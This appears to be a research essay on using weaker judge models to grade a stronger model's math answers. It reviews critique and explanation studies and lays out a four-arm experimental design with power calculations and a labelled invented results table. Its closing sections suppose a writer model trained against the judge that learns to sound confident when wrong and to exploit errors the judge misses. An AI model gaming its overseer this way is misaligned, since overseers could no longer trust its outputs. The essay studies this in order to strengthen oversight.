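The model had to produce critiques even for good summaries, so the presence of a critique didn't reveal a verdict. However, the labelers also saw the model's score for how helpful each critique was likely to be, and could have used it to decide which ones to trust. They could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of those they used. The results on planted flaws therefore show that the critiques contained useful information, but not that labelers had checked it against the passage.

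In 2024, McAleese and colleagues extended this approach to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them. Other contractors compared four critiques at a time and rated whether each identified the known bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nearly all the programs contained a bug, so a critic couldn't score well just by saying that something was wrong. The researchers also trained models to detect tampered programs. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left few obvious traces.

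The raters had a description of the bug, so they could match a critique to it without tracing the program. This helped them measure the critique's content, but it wouldn't show whether a reader without the description could tell a real bug from an invented one. McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors the critic's comments as a first draft for their own reviews. The contractors often deleted comments, which shows some independent judgement, but they also kept many unchanged. Neither study measured whether critiques helped a judge accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which is the outcome where a verdict-only condition matters most.

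In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with its reasons as ways to choose between two answers to the same question. The first method used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the severity of the model's critique of each answer, provided that a human or an automatic check found the critique valid. The estimates worked better for summaries and a logic task, while the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

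A model's verdict can be more informative than its reasons because the model may not be able to put everything it has learned into words. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often contain flaws. Its verdict would then be accurate, but no criticism of the summary's content would explain how the model reached it.

### People given a recommendation, an explanation or only evidence

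Studies of human decisions often include a verdict-only condition, which the critic studies lack. Some participants see only an AI system's recommendation, which is the verdict, while others also see its explanation, which gives the reasons. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues described earlier, the two groups did about equally well.

Researchers have also tested providing evidence without a verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in medical emergencies, describes proposals to replace recommendations with tools that only provide information. It also notes that adding explanations to recommendations has had mixed results.

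*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared these options. The researchers showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group had no help, one saw a recommendation, and one saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. A fourth saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations, and a fifth could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The recommendations came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time.

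Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. To see whether their errors differed, Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts, F the share of false ones, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

**Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)**

**Threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]**

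Sensitivity measures how well someone tells real themes from false ones. The threshold measures how much evidence they need before saying yes.

| Help given | Change in threshold compared with no help |
|---|---:|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from false ones, didn't differ significantly between groups, but people given the explanation were more willing to say yes. If sensitivity is 1 and the threshold without help is 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, a person would accept 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%.

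Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. People without help were very cautious, and a lower threshold also let them recognise more real themes. Whether that is worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With evidence alone, people's threshold stayed about the same, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on their threshold.

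*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared AI advice about shift plans with and without explanations, and used eye-tracking to record where people looked. Explanations didn't significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, but people who had them spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers infer that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. This is reasonable, though a good explanation could also shorten the check by showing people where to look.

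People may also ignore the reasons when they already agree with the verdict. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They often paid little attention to the explanation, especially when the suggestion matched their answer. Those who had spent longer on their own answer were less likely to change it. People with no experience of AI were easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. In a design like this, cases where the person and the AI initially disagree offer the best chance of seeing what the reasons add to the verdict.

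## Designing a study that isolates the argument

A single experiment can include most of the controls described so far. Suppose a strong model (the writer) solves mathematics problems, a weaker model (the judge) grades its answers, and a developer wants to know whether the judge should see the writer's reasoning. Including the reasoning makes every grading call more expensive, so it has to improve the grading enough to justify the cost.

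### Fixing the claim

The claim should specify everything it depends on. For instance, a study might claim that, on competition problems with whole-number answers, this particular judge is better at distinguishing this particular writer's right answers from its wrong ones when given the reasoning as well as the answer. That is a claim about argument lift, measured by balanced accuracy.

The judge has to predict whether the final answer is correct. As Tu and colleagues point out, it therefore makes a mistake if it rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is flawed. But the developer also needs to know whether the judge noticed the flaw. The judge should therefore assess the answer in one call and, when it can see reasoning, identify the first false step, if any, in another. Asking for both in the same call would prompt the judge to look for errors and could change its verdict on the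 answer.

Researchers should write down their predictions, with numerical thresholds, before running any experiments. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested 81 predictions this way. Fifty went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their thresholds. Without the written thresholds, it would have been easy to count all 50 as successes.

### Choosing problems and solutions

Half of the answers should be wrong. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. But wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, so a judge could beat chance by rejecting answers to problems that look difficult. The study can prevent this by having the writer attempt each problem many times, keeping only the problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and choosing at random whether to use a right or a wrong attempt. The writer should number its steps and put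 one operation in each, as Yeadon and colleagues required, so that the judge can name a step.

The study should include some right answers reached through faulty reasoning, because those errors can't be detected from the conclusion. In the physics set of Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 right answers had an error in the reasoning. At that rate, a study that needs 80 such solutions would have to examine about 510 right answers. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, so each solution needs at least two annotators. They should also record whether the answer depends on the error, since most of the errors in the physics set were harmless.

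### Four arms

In every arm, the judge sees the problem and the same proposed answer.

| Arm | What the judge also sees |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Filler | Fluent text, as long as the reasoning, that has no bearing on the answer |
| Reasoning | The writer's solution |
| Corrupted reasoning | The writer's solution with one decisive step made false |

If the judge will have a reference answer in real use, the study also needs the certificate swap described earlier.

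The filler arm shows whether any explanation-like text would change the verdicts, but the choice of text matters. Cai and colleagues found that generic text with no details about the question made judges slightly stricter, while an explanation borrowed from another question in the same field raised the rejection rate for right answers by 30.7 percentage points, presumably because it clearly didn't fit. Borrowed text is therefore a poor neutral control. General remarks about how to approach such problems are safer, as long as their writer hasn't seen the answer. The filler should also match the reasoning's step lengths and amount of hedging, because Zollicoffer and colleagues found that such surface features help predict whether an answer is right.

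*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides a good template for the corrupted arm. It started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for instance by reversing an inequality or swapping two quantities. The other steps stayed the same.

They picked the step at random, but this study needs a decisive one. A step is decisive if someone who continued correctly from the false version would reach a different answer. Leaving the later steps unchanged keeps the answer fixed but creates a jump after the false step, as FORCE can at the end of a trace. The jump is acceptable because a judge that notices it has at least read the reasoning. The study should corrupt one step in every solution, whether its answer is right or wrong, so that the corruption doesn't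 reveal which answers are wrong.

The judge must also look for errors in the uncorrupted solutions. When Mittal and Arike showed three judges the full corrupted solutions, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of them. But they also reported one in 40% to 55% of the uncorrupted solutions. Some of those reports may have been correct, since the solutions came from PRM800K, whose labels contain many mistakes. Even so, the detection rates alone would have greatly overstated how well the judges could tell corrupted solutions from uncorrupted ones.

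### Checking, deference and persuasion

The arms are useful because different kinds of judge should respond to them differently.

| What the judge does | Reasoning compared with answer only | Filler compared with answer only | Corrupted compared with intact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the argument | Accepts more right answers, fewer wrong ones, or both | Little change | Accepts fewer answers and names the false step |
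| Defers to the writer | Little change, because it already accepts nearly everything | Little change | Little change |
| Is persuaded | Accepts more right and wrong answers, by similar amounts | Little change, or more acceptance if any explanation will do | Little change |
| Reads cues such as hesitation | Tells right from wrong better | Little change if the filler is well matched | Little change |

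Cue reading is easy to mistake for checking because the reasoning makes the judge more accurate in both cases. The corrupted arm separates them because a false step should affect a judge that checks the argument, but not one that responds to the writer's tone. Real judges will probably do some of both.

### Running the judge

Each model judge should grade the same items in every arm, in a new conversation each time, so that its earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. Human judges remember what they have read, so each person should see an item in only one arm, with the arms rotated between people.

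A study should keep the answer in the same separate field throughout. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into one response, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in their main format.

Running the answer-only arm twice shows how much the judge's verdicts vary on identical input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one model. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes its output less random, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the model will run that way in practice, because it can bias the scores or increase the variation between questions. Miller recommends averaging several verdicts per question instead. If question difficulty is spread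 evenly, two verdicts per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half.

### How many problems

Because the judge sees the same problems in every arm, only the problems on which its verdict changes provide evidence of a difference. Let d be the share of problems on which the judge is right in one arm and wrong in the other, and let δ be the true difference in accuracy between the arms. The number of problems needed is:

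**n = [z_α/2 · √d + z_β · √(d − δ²)]² / δ²**

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α/2 is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_β is 0.84. Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If 20% of the verdicts differ and the true difference is 5 points:

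**n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.0025)]² / 0.0025 = (0.877 + 0.373)² / 0.0025 ≈ 625**

In this case, the reasoning would change 12.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. If each arm used different problems, detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% would take about 1,370 problems per arm.

| Verdicts that differ | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
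|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 75 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 625 | 155 |
| 40% | 3,480 | 1,250 | 310 |

A pilot should estimate d, because it varies widely between judges. When Tu and colleagues added reasoning to factual answers, Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting to accepting a wrong answer on 34.0% of all items, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 0.6%. The free program G*Power can do a similar calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. It takes d and the ratio of corrected to spoiled verdicts, here 12.5 / 7.5, or about 1.67.

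The usual test for paired verdicts is McNemar's. If b verdicts improve and c get worse, the test statistic is (b − c) / √(b + c), and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends this version, or one called mid-p, over the exact conditional test, which misses more real differences.

The 625 problems are enough for one main comparison, between the reasoning and answer-only arms. If the comparisons involving the filler and corrupted arms were also treated as main comparisons, the study would have to correct for making three. The strictest significance threshold this correction could set would require about 835 problems. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can apply such corrections and calculate sample sizes.

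Smaller subgroups give much less precise results. If 20% of verdicts differ, 320 wrong answers are enough to detect a change of about 7 points in false acceptance, but 80 right answers with faulty reasoning are enough to detect only changes of about 14 points or more. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which included a placebo arm, illustrates the problem. Two model judges were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebo text. The differences weren't significant, but with only 60 cases, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

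### Several solutions to one problem

Collecting three solutions to each of 625 problems gives 1,875 verdicts per arm, but they are not independent, because a problem that confuses the judge will probably affect its verdicts on all three solutions. If the changes in verdict between two arms have a correlation of 0.5 within a problem, the variance is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be for independent items. The 1,875 solutions then provide about as much information as 940 independent ones, and a calculation that ignores the correlation gives a standard error about 29% too small.

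On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

The remedy is to resample whole problems, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 625 problems at random from the original 625, allowing repeats. Each time a problem is drawn, all its solutions and their verdicts in every arm are included. The analyst then calculates the difference in balanced accuracy for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. Yeadon and colleagues used this method for their physics questions.

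### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented. They describe a study of 640 problems with one solution each. Half the answers are right, and 80 of those right answers come from faulty reasoning.

| Invented results | Answer only | Filler | Reasoning | Corrupted reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers with sound reasoning, accepted (of 240) | 70% | 65% | 90% | 85% |
| Right answers with faulty reasoning, accepted (of 80) | 70% | 65% | 90% | 85% |
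| Wrong answers accepted (of 320) | 40% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Judge names the step chosen for corruption (of the 240 sound solutions) | – | – | 5% | 20% |
| Judge names the original false step (of the 80 faulty solutions) | – | – | 10% | – |

When the answer is right and the reasoning is sound, showing the reasoning raises acceptance by 20 points. Filler lowers it by 5, so extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. Making a decisive step false lowers acceptance by only 5 points, to 85%, so three quarters of the rise doesn't depend on that step being true.

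In the first two arms, the judge should treat right answers with faulty reasoning like the answers in the row above, because it can't see the writer's reasoning. In the reasoning arm, a judge that checked the argument would accept fewer of the answers with faulty reasoning, but this judge accepts 90% of both groups.

For wrong answers, acceptance rises from 40% to 50%, so the reasoning leads the judge to accept 32 more of them. This is the figure to worry about if the verdicts will serve as a training reward.

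The reasoning raises balanced accuracy by 5 points. If it corrected 80 verdicts and made 48 correct ones wrong, McNemar's statistic is 32 / √128 = 2.83, which is significant (p ≈ 0.005). The gain comes entirely from accepting more right answers. Half of it remains after the corruption, which suggests cue reading, though the study is too small to measure a 2.5-point difference reliably.

The judge names the step chosen for corruption in 20% of the corrupted solutions and the same step in 5% of the intact ones. It therefore does some checking, but misses most of the false steps.

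The judge finds only 10% of the writer's own errors, possibly because they are subtler than the planted ones. If so, a good result on planted errors wouldn't guarantee a good result on natural ones.

A study with only the answer-only and reasoning arms would have correctly reported a significant benefit from the reasoning, but this would be little evidence of whether the judge can evaluate an argument. A developer who only needs better grades for this writer's current answers might still show the judge the reasoning, if accepting a right answer matters as much as rejecting a wrong one.

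### Failures to look for

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge already knows the answer | It solves most problems alone, and its answer-only score is close to 100% | Use harder or newer problems |
| Style gives the corruption away | A simple classifier can pick out the corrupted steps without seeing the problem | Have the same model paraphrase the matching step in the intact version |
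| Deleting the answer also removes reasoning | Deleting another passage of equal length has a similar effect | Leave the text whole and show the answer in every arm |
| The judge's prompt names the error | It finds planted errors but few natural ones, or its false alarms change sharply under a neutral prompt | Describe the task without mentioning altered steps |
| The filler looks suspicious | Acceptance falls far below the answer-only level | Use more neutral text |
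| The prompt handicaps one arm | The benefit shrinks under a simpler prompt | Test two prompts and report both |

When a judge can already answer the questions correctly, reasoning can't help it much but can still mislead it. Cai and colleagues tested this by showing judges deliberately wrong answers to easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for the wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

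If a judge's verdicts barely change after a deletion, as they might under a test like REMOVE, the missing text may have been unimportant, or the judge may not have noticed the gap. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps from their solutions and asked judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while a model that knew what was missing gave an average of 2.2.

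Prompts can distort the comparison even if they don't mention an error. In the critic study, removing the sceptical instructions helped the judge in the answer-only arm but not when it saw the critic's opening. This surprised Elasky and colleagues, which is a good reason to test prompts rather than assume that stricter instructions make a better judge.

### What the design leaves open

Adding problems narrows the confidence interval for the judges the study tested but doesn't show how other judges would behave. The design requires answers that the researchers can verify, so applying its results to open research questions is an extrapolation. The design also can't show whether the reasoning reflects how the writer reached its answer. The tests with altered questions come closer to measuring that.

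The study's largest gap is that it doesn't test writers trained to persuade the judge. Its writer's only task is to solve the problems, so the writer's confidence may be a useful sign that its answer is right. If training rewards the writer whenever the judge accepts its answer, the writer can learn to sound just as confident when it is wrong, and a judge that relied on tone would lose its advantage. A judge that checks steps could also fail if the writer learned which kinds of error the judge misses. Elasky and colleagues also leave this open, because they didn't train their writers against the judge.

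Telling a writer to be persuasive isn't an adequate substitute for training. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, and on average the resulting arguments misled judges no more than plain explanations did. Explanations with more persuasive rhetoric weren't more effective either. A model trained against one judge has thousands of chances to learn what that judge accepts, including things that no list of techniques would contain.

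A developer could extend the study by saving checkpoints of the writer during such training and rebuilding all four arms from each one, with the same judge. If the false acceptance rate rose in the reasoning arm but changed little in the answer-only arm, that would suggest the writer is learning to persuade. A good result at one checkpoint wouldn't guarantee the same later in training.
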